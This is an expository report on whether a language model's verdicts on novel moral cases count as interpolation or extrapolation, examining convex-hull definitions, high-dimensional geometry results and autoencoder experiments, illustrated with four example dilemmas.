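# Whether novel moral cases lie inside or outside a language model's training distribution

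## The question, the terms and four example cases

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. People ask such models moral questions, such as whether a lie was excusable, whether a clinic should grant an unusual request, or who owes what to whom after a divorce. Some of the situations they describe resemble thousands in the model's training data, and some seem to have no precedent. How far to trust an answer about an unprecedented situation depends partly on whether the model is filling in between examples it learned from or going beyond them.

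Whether a moral case falls inside or outside the training data depends on how "inside" is defined. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a definition that puts almost every new input outside. Under that definition, almost every new moral question would count as novel, so the word would no longer help distinguish between cases. Other definitions put nearly every input inside.

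In this report, a case is a described situation that calls for a moral verdict, and one case can have many wordings. A verdict is the model's answer about what is right, wrong or permissible in the case. A consideration is a feature of the case that counts morally for or against an act, such as a promise or a risk of harm. A novelty measure is any rule for scoring how far a case goes beyond the training data.

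### How a language model comes to give verdicts

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network on text from the web, books and other sources, and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Nobody labels this text as moral or immoral, but it contains many moral judgments, in places such as advice columns, court reports, novels and forum arguments. A network that predicts such text well has to learn some of the patterns in those judgments.

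In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for those regularities in 14 open models. Seven had only been pretrained, and the other seven were the versions that developers had trained further as assistants. For each of five broad moral concerns from psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), they found a direction in each model's internal activity. They then used Reddit posts with human labels to test whether each direction separated posts about its concern from a baseline of merely conventional matters. All seven pretrained models already showed a gap for every concern, though some gaps were small, with a range of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Further training widened the gap in some model families and narrowed it in others.

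The further training usually has two steps, which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied separately in *Value Drifts*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of an instruction and a good response, again by raising the probability of the response. In preference optimization, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. One common method uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that maps a text to a single number approximating human preference (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026). The language model then trains to produce responses that get high numbers while staying close to its starting point.

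Bhatia and colleagues asked small open models 550 value-laden questions at many points during fine-tuning and preference optimization, and classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Fine-tuning caused most of the change in stance, and most of that change came early. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model fine-tuned on synthetic instructions barely became more neutral and moved towards support instead. Preference optimization on standard data changed little, because the chosen and rejected responses mostly took the same stances. It could shift the model's stances when the researchers used artificial data in which the two responses clearly differed.

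A model's "training data" consists of at least three bodies of data, and a case might appear constantly in the pretraining text but never in the preference comparisons. Anyone who calls a case outside the training data therefore has to say which data they mean. The pretraining text is the natural place to start because it is by far the largest. But a case could be familiar from pretraining while the model's stance on it comes from a much smaller fine-tuning set that never covers it directly.

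### Inputs as points in a space

Any fixed-length list of numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The input space is the space of raw inputs, before the model has processed them. Text is harder than images to represent this way because it enters the model as a sequence of tokens. A long description of a case therefore has more coordinates than a short one, and there is no obvious way to place both in the same space.

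Researchers therefore tend to look deeper inside the network. Each layer turns its input into new lists of numbers, called activation vectors, and the space these occupy is called a representation space. Yu and colleagues take the activation vector at the last token of a text, at whichever layer they are examining. In these models, the vector at the last token can include information from every earlier token, so it can reflect the whole text. Texts of any length thus become single points in a space with the same number of dimensions, usually several thousand. Each layer has its own space, so the choice of layer matters, and two wordings of a case may lie close together at one layer and far apart at another. In the Llama models, the features most aligned with moral concerns peaked around layers 15 to 19, while in Qwen3-30B, a model from another family, they peaked in the final layers.

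If training examples are represented as points, "inside" can mean inside their convex hull. In two dimensions, if each example is a nail in a board, the hull is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the nails, including the edge. In general, the hull of the points x₁, …, xₖ is the set of all weighted averages w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ whose weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

The hull of three nails at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) is the triangle with those nails as its corners. The point (1, 1) is in the hull because it is a weighted average of the nails, with a weight of one half on the first and a quarter on each of the other two. The point (3, 3) is outside because its coordinates add up to 6, while those of any weighted average of the nails add up to at most 4. The same definition applies in any number of dimensions.

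### Three meanings of "interpolation"

The word interpolation turns up in this literature with three meanings, and arguments often slide from one to another.

Statisticians sometimes use "interpolation" to mean that a model fits its training data with zero error, as a curve does when it passes through every dot on a graph. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing this "interpolation regime" with the geometric sense of the word, because fitting the training data perfectly doesn't determine where a new case lies relative to that data. The statistical sense also suits language models poorly, since the same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no model can predict every continuation with certainty.

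Balestriero and colleagues adopt the geometric notion. In the hull sense, a model interpolates when it judges a point inside the convex hull of the training points and extrapolates when it judges a point outside it.

A third usage is based on closeness to the training examples. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) uses François Chollet's phrase "local generalization" for the idea that a network does well near its training examples and worse further away, with no sudden drop at the edge of the hull. The three nails show how much this can differ from the hull sense. The point (1.5, 1.5) is inside the hull but more than 2 units from the nearest nail, while (−0.1, −0.1) is outside the hull but about 0.14 units from a nail. If closeness is what matters, the outside point is easier to judge.

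*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) still uses the terms loosely. It calls the language model a "statistical interpolator" that cannot go beyond "the manifold of its training data", meaning the surface on which the data lie. To test that description on a moral case, a reader first has to choose a space, and then decide whether "beyond" means outside the hull or far from the data by some measure of distance.

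### New examples and new sources

A case can be absent from the training set without being out-of-distribution. A case is in-distribution if the random process that produced the training data also produced it, and out-of-distribution if a different process did. Suppose part of the training text came from a newspaper's advice column. If an ordinary reader writes to the column next week about a quarrel nobody has described before, the letter is new but still in-distribution, because it comes from the same readership with the same kinds of trouble.

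A new point can be in-distribution and still fall outside the hull of the training points. If a process drops points at random on the rim of a circle, the hull of fifty training points is a polygon with its corners on the rim. The fifty-first point falls outside that polygon, and a new point would still fall outside the hull after fifty thousand. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses a drawing of this kind to show that new samples from an unchanged source can require extrapolation, and notes that in high dimensions most of the mass lies near the boundary anyway. The centre of the circle, by contrast, is well inside the hull but out of distribution, because the process never produces it.

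For language models, the harder problem is saying what the process was. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data are difficult to define for models with massive pretraining, so it starts with a toy model trained on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. The experimenters then misspell a chosen share of the words, so they can be nearly certain that the resulting inputs come from outside the training distribution. No one can be that certain that a moral case lies outside the distribution of a web-scale corpus. The usual examples of shift do not help much either. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes of language, subject area and task, along with words that acquire new senses. An unheard-of dilemma in plain English might not count as a shift on that list, although a familiar one in dense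 legal jargon would.

Even "absent from the training set" needs a careful definition. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) asks whether a text is novel just because it doesn't appear word for word in the pretraining data. For moral cases, that is surely not enough. A training text with the same content as a test item in different words is a semantic duplicate, and a model trained on the duplicate has, for most purposes, been trained on the case.

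### What a usable measure has to do

Four requirements separate a novelty measure that researchers could test from a label they apply by feel.

1. It must put some cases inside and some outside. A measure on which every case is novel, or none is, cannot tell anyone which verdicts deserve extra suspicion.

2. Researchers must be able to compute it without looking at the model's verdict. If a case counts as novel because the model got it wrong, then "models do badly on novel cases" is true by definition and no experiment could refute it.

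3. It must give the same answer when someone merely rewords the case. Verdicts themselves often fail this. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". If the novelty score also moved with the labels, a bad verdict on a strange case could be due to the strangeness or to the typography, and the score would not help to tell which.

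4. It must predict something about how well the model judges. Bonnasse-Gahot ran this kind of test on small image classifiers. In a setting where about half of the test images fell inside the hull, distance to the nearest training image predicted errors more reliably than hull membership did.

The fourth requirement is harder to meet in ethics than in image recognition, where every picture has a correct label. A moral test needs a substitute for that label, such as agreement with careful human judges, or verdicts that change when a relevant consideration changes and stay the same otherwise. The fourth requirement is also in tension with the third, because a measure that ignores wording cannot predict the errors that wording causes. At most, it can predict a model's average performance on a case across many phrasings.

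### Four cases

The first case is a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway tram in Porto is heading for five people, and Marta can pull a lever that sends it down a siding, where it will kill one person. Clearer Thinking, a website on reasoning and decision-making, describes the standard version, in which people say whether they would pull the lever. The Porto version is hard to classify because its exact words may not appear in the training text, yet hardly anyone would call the case new.

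For the second, move to a base on Mars. A crew member tells a colleague that tonight's dinner is off, which is a lie, because the others are preparing a surprise party for her. Here the setting is one that nobody has ever lived in, and everything that bears on the verdict is ordinary. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, uses an earthbound version: lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine for a surprise party, and deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Mars ought to matter about as much as Tuesday does. (A lie about the air supply would be another matter.)

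The third case comes from a *Nature* paper on testing moral competence, by Google DeepMind and university researchers. A man is infertile, and his father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child. The man who raises the child will also be its genetic half-brother. According to Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the researchers wanted a situation that looks like incest on the surface but is unlikely to appear in training data. A model that rejects it only because of that resemblance is probably matching patterns.

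The usual objections to incest apply only partly to a father donating sperm to his son. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine traces the taboo to worries about birth defects and social disruption. Its ethics committee's opinion, *Family members as gamete donors or gestational carriers* (2024), finds no genetic risk from consanguinity in father-to-son donation, which also involves no sexual relations. The committee accepts donation from parent to adult child in limited situations. It still has some concern about family pressure and tangled relationships, so the social worry remains in a weaker form.

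People also find such cases hard to judge. Klitzman (2017), in *Unconventional combinations of prospective parents*, interviewed 27 fertility-clinic staff and 10 patients, and found that clinicians could react to a family donation with disgust, as if it were incest, and conclude only on analysis that it was not. Clearer Thinking explains that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls a related reaction moral dumbfounding, in which people are confident that an act is wrong but can't give a reason. The donation case is awkward for a novelty measure because it strikes most readers as new, yet a model's training data may well include both the professional guidance that covers it and Live Science's *Family Ties*, which reported a public debate about it.

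In the last case, a company has copied a woman's mind, and both copies are now running. The company wants to erase a painful memory from one copy and asks the other, who agrees on her behalf. Duplicated minds are common in fiction but have never existed, so the training text may describe the situation often without including any judgment about a real case. Ordinary rules about consent allow one person to decide for another in special circumstances, but they assume that the two have separate pasts. These copies share every memory up to the moment of copying, and it is unclear whether that makes the other copy's consent more like her own or no different from a stranger's.

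## The claim that almost every new input is extrapolation

In the hull sense, a new case counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside, whatever the case is about. Balestriero and colleagues argue that in spaces with many dimensions, new cases nearly always lie outside. They were challenging a common assumption in machine learning that models perform worse when they extrapolate than when they interpolate. Their argument has five steps.

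1. A model interpolates on an input if the input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs. Otherwise it extrapolates.

2. In spaces of more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies in that hull, given the amounts of data that present computers can handle.

3. So the models in use extrapolate on nearly everything people give them.

4. Those models perform very well, on some tasks better than people.

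5. So extrapolation in this sense is not necessarily something to avoid, and hull membership does not indicate how well a model will generalize.

The second half of step 5 depends more on step 3 than on step 4. If nearly every input is outside the hull, then the inputs a model gets right and the inputs it gets wrong are both outside, so hull membership can't distinguish them. This would also be true of a mediocre model. That helps with moral cases, because there is no agreed answer key for establishing step 4. Hull membership could fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones even if people still disagreed about which verdicts were right.

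Most of the weight therefore falls on step 2, which Balestriero and colleagues support with a theorem and a set of experiments.

### How to check whether a point is in the hull

To check a point x against training points x₁, …, x_N, one looks for weights such that

x = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_N = 1.

The only unknowns are the weights. Each of the d coordinates of x gives one linear equation in the weights, and the requirement that they add up to 1 gives another. Finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The solver either finds suitable weights, which means x is inside, or shows that none exist.

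With the three nails at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (3, 3) requires 4w₂ = 3 and 4w₃ = 3. So w₂ and w₃ are both 0.75, which makes w₁ −0.5 and puts the point outside the hull. The line where the two coordinates add up to 5 also shows this, because all three nails are on one side and (3, 3) is on the other. A point is outside the hull exactly when such a line, or its flat equivalent in more dimensions, separates it from the nails.

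Laura Ruis's online walkthrough of the paper uses a similar check. It finds the weights that minimize the squared distance between x and the weighted average, and counts x as inside the hull if that distance is practically zero. None of these methods uses the model's verdict, so hull membership meets the requirement that a novelty measure be computable without it.

### What Bárány and Füredi proved

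The theorem comes from Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. They pick n points uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball and study the probability that no point lies in the convex hull of the others. As d grows, this probability tends to 1 if n = 2^(d/2) · d^(−ε), and to 0 if n = 2^(d/2) · d^(3/4+ε), for any fixed ε above zero. The change therefore happens somewhere around 2^(d/2) points.

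Balestriero and colleagues restate this as a result about one new point. They say the chance that the point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it. Only half of this restatement follows from the original result.

The "outside" half does follow. If N is below 2^(d/2)/d, then for large d, N + 1 is still below Bárány and Füredi's lower bound with ε = ½, so the chance that the original N points and the new one are all vertices of their hull tends to 1. When they are, the new point lies outside the hull of the other N.

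The "inside" half does not show that a particular point is likely to be inside. Above the upper bound, it becomes nearly certain that *some* point among the n lies in the hull of the others, but any particular point's chance could be as low as about 1/n. The birthday problem has a similar gap. In a room of 23 people, two people more likely than not share a birthday, but a newcomer needs 253 people in the room to have an even chance of matching one of them.

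### How many points it takes to fill a ball or a cube

For points spread uniformly through a ball, the chance that a new one falls inside the hull is the share of the ball's volume that the hull is expected to fill. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) shows that this share switches from near 0 to near 1 at around d^((d+1)/2) points when d is large. So over a huge range of N, from about 2^(d/2) to about d^(d/2), the restated theorem predicts that a new point will almost certainly be inside the hull, when it will almost certainly be outside.

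*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) describes the shape of the transition. With n = (d/2x)^(d/2) points, the share of the ball that their convex hull fills tends to e^(−x) as the dimension d grows. The hull fills half the ball when x = ln 2, or about 0.69.

Cubes take fewer points to fill. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid, 1992) found that it takes about 2.136^d points drawn from inside the cube, or about 1.213^d drawn from its corners. For points from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the 2018 paper puts the switch at about e^(d/2). The figures below include d = 512 because that is the size of the image representations in the experiments discussed later.

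| Number of points | d = 30 | d = 100 | d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the restated theorem, 2^(d/2)/d | 1,092 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10⁷⁴ |
| To fill half a ball | 10²⁰ | 10⁹³ | 10⁶⁵⁷ |
| To enclose most new Gaussian points | 3.3 million | 5 × 10²¹ | 10¹¹¹ |
| To fill most of a cube, from points inside it | 8 billion | 9 × 10³² | 6 × 10¹⁶⁸ |
| To fill most of a cube, from its corners | 330 | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴² |

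These formulas hold in the limit as d goes to infinity, so for finite d they give orders of magnitude at best. At d = 30, the figure for the ball is probably too low by a few powers of ten.

The mistake in the restatement does not weaken the argument, because filling a ball takes far more points than the restated threshold implies. Other shapes also need many points. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) proves that at least exponentially many are needed for log-concave distributions, a broad family of distributions on convex bodies. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) shows that exponentially many are also enough for the simplex, the generalization of a triangle. A training set of a trillion examples (10¹²) would be smaller than every figure in the d = 100 column except the last.

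The last row is easy to misread. A few hundred random corners may be enough to fill most of a 30-dimensional cube, but a new corner never falls in the hull of other corners, however many there are. The hull can cover almost the whole space and still miss every new example if new examples appear only at the corners, as they do with text.

### A curve, three image collections and learned features

Real data do not fill balls evenly; photographs, for example, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. If the data lie on a surface with low intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it), a modest training set might be enough to surround new points.

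Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data, running 500,000 trials for each estimate. As Ruis reads their plot for Gaussian data, a new point has an even chance of being inside with about 10 training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. They then sampled points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through the same spaces. The number of samples needed again rose steeply with the dimension of the space, and they concluded that it grows exponentially even though a single number locates any point on the curve. When they placed four-dimensional Gaussian data in larger and larger flat spaces, the number needed stayed the same. They concluded that the number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, which they call d*.

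Low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee interpolation. Given any finite set of training points on the curve y = x², a new point on the curve lies outside their convex hull, because every training point is strictly above the tangent at the new point. This holds however many samples there are. The claim that the data requirement grows exponentially is less secure, because the plots cover only a few low dimensions and the rate depends on the curve. A path that ran straight along the edges of a simplex would need just a few samples per edge, because a new point is inside the hull as soon as it has a neighbour on each side along its edge. The total would then grow only with the number of edges, so the data requirement is not always exponential.

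"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" also tests real data from three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). In one test, only a central patch of each image was kept. As the patch grew, the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images fell roughly exponentially, and it became negligible long before the patch covered the whole image.

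One objection is that networks turn raw pixels into learned features before classifying an image, and interpolation might happen among those features. To test this, the experimenters took the 512-number representation of each image from ResNet18, a common image network, once with random starting weights and once after training on ImageNet. For comparison, they also reduced the raw images to 512 numbers with a random linear map. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 coordinates at random and counted the test images inside the hull.

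| Test images inside the training hull | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random linear map | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST, untrained network | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST, trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, random linear map | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR, untrained network | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR, trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, random linear map | 81% | 48% | 22% |
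| ImageNet, untrained network | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet, trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The 30-coordinate column understates the result. Dropping coordinates can bring an outside point inside but cannot push an inside point out, because the same weights still reproduce the point on the remaining coordinates. The share inside in all 512 dimensions is therefore no higher than the share in any 30 of them. For photographs, fewer new images fall inside with 30 learned coordinates than with 30 from a random map. Training separates images by class but does not surround new images with old ones.

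The random choice of coordinates is the main weakness. A trained network may rely on a few particular combinations of its 512 numbers, and critics reply that most new inputs could fall inside the hull if we consider only those combinations.

A two-dimensional plot can make a point look as if it is inside the hull of the other data when it is outside. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to plot all the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of the rest, but many looked surrounded in the plots. So if a researcher plots moral cases this way and a new one appears among the old, it may still be outside their hull.

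### How far outside the images are

In the hull sense, a point counts as outside whether it is just beyond the hull or far from it. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far outside test images lie. All the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (the ten-class version of CIFAR) were outside the training hull in pixel space. For each image, Yousefzadeh computed the nearest point of the hull, again by minimizing a squared distance over the allowed weights.

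For CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. The two most distant points of the hull are 13,621 units apart, and two training images are 4,838 units apart on average, so the gap is moderate but too large to dismiss as noise. When Yousefzadeh scrambled the pixels of all the images, the test images were again outside the hull, but orders of magnitude farther away. Real test images are therefore related to the training images in a way that can't be seen just by checking whether they are inside the hull, and their distance from it seems more informative.

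The result also held in learned features. The last layers of Yousefzadeh's ResNet reduce each CIFAR-10 image to 4,096 numbers and then to 64, and every test image was outside the hull in both spaces. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, points out that 64 is well below the 100 dimensions in the claim by Balestriero and colleagues. The result in 64 dimensions is stronger evidence than a random draw of 30 coordinates, because the network classifies each image from those 64 numbers alone.

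If classifiers work outside the hull, something other than the training points must determine what they do there. Yousefzadeh illustrated this by training small networks on two groups of points in a plane. The networks all separated the training points perfectly, but different training procedures led to different boundaries outside the hull. Two language models could likewise agree on every moral judgment in a shared training set but disagree about a new case because of training choices unrelated to ethics.

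Yousefzadeh also separates moderate extrapolation, within the scope of what a model has learned, from extrapolation beyond that scope. A model trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat. The digit is outside the convex hull of the training data, but so is an ordinary new photograph of a cat, so hull membership can't distinguish an input the model can sensibly classify from one it can't. People have this distinction in mind when they call a moral case genuinely novel, so identifying such cases requires some other measure.

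### Every text is a corner

The claim about images is that new inputs *almost* never fall inside the hull, but one can prove a simpler and stronger claim about text coded token by token.

The simplest way to turn a token into numbers is one-hot coding. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each token becomes a list of V numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in that token's position. A text of L tokens becomes L such lists joined end to end. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a 200-token description of a moral case is a point with 20 million coordinates, each 0 or 1.

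If we multiply the coordinates of two texts of length L pair by pair and add up the products, the total, written x·y, is the number of positions at which the texts have the same token. This total is L for a text and itself, and at most L − 1 for two different texts.

Suppose that a new text x did lie in the hull of the training texts x₁, …, x_N, so that x = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N. Multiplying both sides by x in the same way gives

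L = w₁(x·x₁) + … + w_N(x·x_N).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of numbers no larger than L. It can equal L only if every training text with positive weight matches x at all L positions and is therefore identical to x. So a text lies in the hull of the training texts only if the training set contains it word for word.

If a training set contains only the two-word texts "lying harms", "stealing helps" and "stealing harms", then the new text "lying helps" is extrapolation, even though it only recombines words that have already appeared in the same positions. It matches the three training texts at one, one and zero positions, and no weighted average of those numbers can reach two, the number of positions at which the new text matches itself.

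In geometric terms, each possible text is a corner of a polytope, a flat-sided shape that can have any number of dimensions, and no corner lies in the hull of other corners. The proof doesn't depend on high dimension, since it works even for one-word texts with a vocabulary of two words. More training data brings a text inside the hull only if it includes that exact text. The proof also covers texts of different lengths, because blank tokens can pad short texts to a fixed length.

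A different coding might avoid this. Language models convert each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few thousand learned numbers. If all the embeddings are different and have the same Euclidean length, the proof still holds. If their lengths differ, one token's embedding could lie in the hull of the others, and some unseen texts might then fall inside the hull of the training texts.

The same thing happens deeper in the network. Many models apply layer normalization, which rescales each activation vector to almost exactly the same length, so the vectors lie very nearly on a sphere. No point on a sphere lies in the hull of other points on it. A learned rescaling then usually turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, which has the same property. Every new text is therefore outside the hull in this space too, unless its vector happens to be identical or extremely close to that of a training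 text.

Some ways of coding text do place new texts inside the region that the training texts enclose. One records only each token's share of the text, which puts "yes no" halfway between "yes yes" and "no no". But this coding discards word order, so "Ann lied to Ben" and "Ben lied to Ann" become the same point, and judging a moral case often depends on knowing who did what to whom.

### The four cases under the hull test

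When inputs are coded token by token, the Porto tram case lies outside the hull, and so counts as extrapolation, unless someone has already published its exact description. The same is true of the copied minds, the lie about the surprise party on Mars, and the father's sperm donation. By this measure, the tram case is as novel as the others, even though its dilemma is familiar.

If the tram description did appear in the training text word for word, it would be inside the hull. Changing "lever" to "switch" would then move it outside, although the moral considerations are the same. Hull membership thus fails the requirement that rewording should not affect a novelty score. It also nearly fails the requirement that some cases fall on each side, because only verbatim copies of training text fall inside.

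If every case a model has not seen verbatim counts as extrapolation, the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation cannot explain why some verdicts on those cases are better than others. Those cases include nearly all that anyone would want to ask about. Someone who compared verdicts on memorized passages with verdicts on everything else might well find a difference, but it would be a finding about memorization.

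### A prediction of collapse outside the hull

In a later paper, *The Novelty Horizon H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua instead use the hull to help define a limit on what a language model can do reliably. They claim that a task is beyond this limit if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning missing from the correlations the model has learned, or information from after the end of its training data. They predict that performance declines smoothly towards this limit and then collapses abruptly beyond it.

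If text is coded token by token, the hull condition implies that the only thing a language model can do reliably is recite. Kimuya and colleagues do not believe this, since they list summarizing the literature and completing code among the tasks that people can safely hand to a model. A summary of a new article and a new piece of code are both new texts, so both lie outside the hull. The image results are also evidence against an abrupt collapse at the hull's edge, because classifiers do well on test sets that lie wholly outside it.

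Their definition allows a different space, "for instance, via token embeddings or feature representations", but someone would still have to choose that space and check which tasks fall inside. They give only a verbal argument that their own test task falls outside, which is that no mixture of texts about resistors, diodes and random noise could reproduce the measurements from a circuit that combines all three. That may be true, but it is equally true of most ordinary requests, whose answers are not weighted averages of documents either.

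In the experiment, a GPT-5.2-class model wrote a script to simulate a short circuit with diodes, and the output was compared with real measurements. Given only the basic voltages and currents, the model produced data that fitted Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. In the real circuit the mismatch was about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms, because the voltage and current sensors each add noise. Given the full experimental procedure, the model produced data with far too many extreme values, all in a low voltage range where the diodes' characteristic effect does not appear.

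These failures are good evidence that the model simulated this circuit badly, but poor evidence about the hull. Kimuya and colleagues chose the circuit because, on their account, it meets all three conditions, so the failures could come from missing causal knowledge or missing information just as well as from the circuit lying outside the hull. Calculating one quantity exactly from another and leaving out the sensor noise looks like an ordinary modelling error. To test the hull condition alone, an experimenter would need pairs of tasks that differ in hull membership but not in the other two conditions. If text is coded token by token, the task inside the hull in each pair would have to be a passage copied from the training data.

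## Interpolation in the few coordinates a network has learned

Balestriero and colleagues found that new images mostly fall outside the convex hull of the training images, both in pixel space and in a network's activation space. Bonnasse-Gahot accepts those results but thinks they come from measuring in the wrong coordinates. A layer may have hundreds of activations even though its activation vectors all lie on a curved surface that can be described with a handful of coordinates. In that case, the relevant hull is the one in those few coordinates.

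This reply rests on the manifold hypothesis, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, describe as the idea that data such as images and text lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. Balestriero and colleagues had already tried data of this kind, using a winding curve on which one number locates any point. But they took the hull in the space around the curve, while Bonnasse-Gahot takes it along the curve.

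### Two points on a quarter circle

Suppose all inputs lie on a quarter circle of radius 1, and the training set has just two, at 0 and 90 degrees. In ordinary coordinates these are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their hull is the straight segment between them, where the coordinates add up to 1. A new input at 45 degrees is at about (0.71, 0.71). Its coordinates add up to about 1.41, so it lies outside the hull, about 0.29 away.

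A single number, the angle, also locates every point on the arc. The training points are at 0 and 90 degrees, and their hull contains every angle in between. The new input is at 45 degrees, inside the hull, so it is interpolation in this description even though it was extrapolation in the earlier one.

Bonnasse-Gahot gives a similar example with two artificial neurons, each of which responds most strongly to one stimulus and more weakly to stimuli further away. As the stimulus moves from one training value to another, the pair of responses traces a curve that bends away from the straight line between its endpoints. Every stimulus in between is therefore inside the hull of the training stimuli, but its pair of responses is outside the hull of the training responses. The same happens with three neurons and a two-dimensional stimulus. If the training stimuli form a circle, the stimuli within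 the circle are inside their hull, but the responses to them are all outside the hull of the training responses.

### The experiment on image classifiers

In a real network nobody knows the surface's coordinates in advance, so Bonnasse-Gahot used a second network to find them.

1. Train a classifier whose last hidden layer has 128 units, then freeze it. Bonnasse-Gahot did this with fully connected and convolutional networks of several sizes, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

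2. Record the 128 activations for each training image and train an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a network that has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer, called the bottleneck. Here the bottleneck had 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. The autoencoder learned only to make its reconstructions close to the originals and received no image labels.

3. Run the test images through the classifier, but replace their 128 activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions before the output layer. If the classifier is still as accurate as before, the bottleneck has kept what the output layer needs.

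4. Use the bottleneck values as coordinates and count the test images that fall inside the hull of the training images.

To check the method, Bonnasse-Gahot made ten artificial classes whose centres lay in a space of known dimension, and placed them in a 32-dimensional input space. Accuracy with the reconstructed activations rose with the number of bottleneck units until that number reached the true dimension, then levelled off at the original network's accuracy.

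The classifiers kept their accuracy on the image collections with 8 bottleneck units, and sometimes with 4. Nearly all test images lay inside the training hull when the bottleneck had 2, 4 or 8 units, and about half did when it had 16. The more accurate classifiers needed fewer coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks interpolate, even by the hull definition, and that the better ones interpolate more.

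### How much the small number of coordinates proves

This result is informative mainly because it shows that a classifier can work from only eight learned coordinates, which means that most of the variation in its 128 activations has little effect on its output. The high share of test images inside the hull is less informative, because tens of thousands of training images will surround almost any image when there are so few coordinates. Most test images were already inside the hull when Balestriero and colleagues kept 10 random coordinates from an untrained network, so a very different result was very unlikely with eight learned ones.

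The analyst also partly chooses the number of coordinates. If a bottleneck of 8 coordinates keeps the accuracy, one of 16 should too, but going from 8 to 16 moves about half of the test images from interpolation to extrapolation. Using the smallest bottleneck that passes the accuracy check is a reasonable rule, but it favours the answer "inside".

Even with the number of coordinates fixed, the hull depends on how the autoencoder lays them out. Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and a new point is (1, 1.2). The new point is outside the hull, because the second coordinate is never larger than the first anywhere in the hull. If the autoencoder records the square of the second coordinate instead, the training points become (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 4), and the new point becomes (1, 1.44), which is inside. Squaring loses no information here, since the square root recovers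 the original value. Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct its input doesn't particularly favour either layout. This problem doesn't arise with a single coordinate, as on the quarter circle, because any relabelling that keeps the points in order also keeps which points lie between which others.

The few coordinates may also reflect the labels more than the images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarizes earlier work on "neural collapse", in which a deep classifier's activations for each class shrink towards a single point as training goes on. With C classes, those points form the corners of a simplex with C − 1 dimensions. A network trained on the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 therefore needs at most nine flat coordinates, however varied the images are, and a curved description can use fewer. If collapse were complete, every new photograph would land on one of ten training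 points and count as inside, including the photographs that the network got wrong. Similarly, a network trained only to sort moral cases into "permissible" and "wrong" might need just one coordinate, and nearly every case would fall between its two ends.

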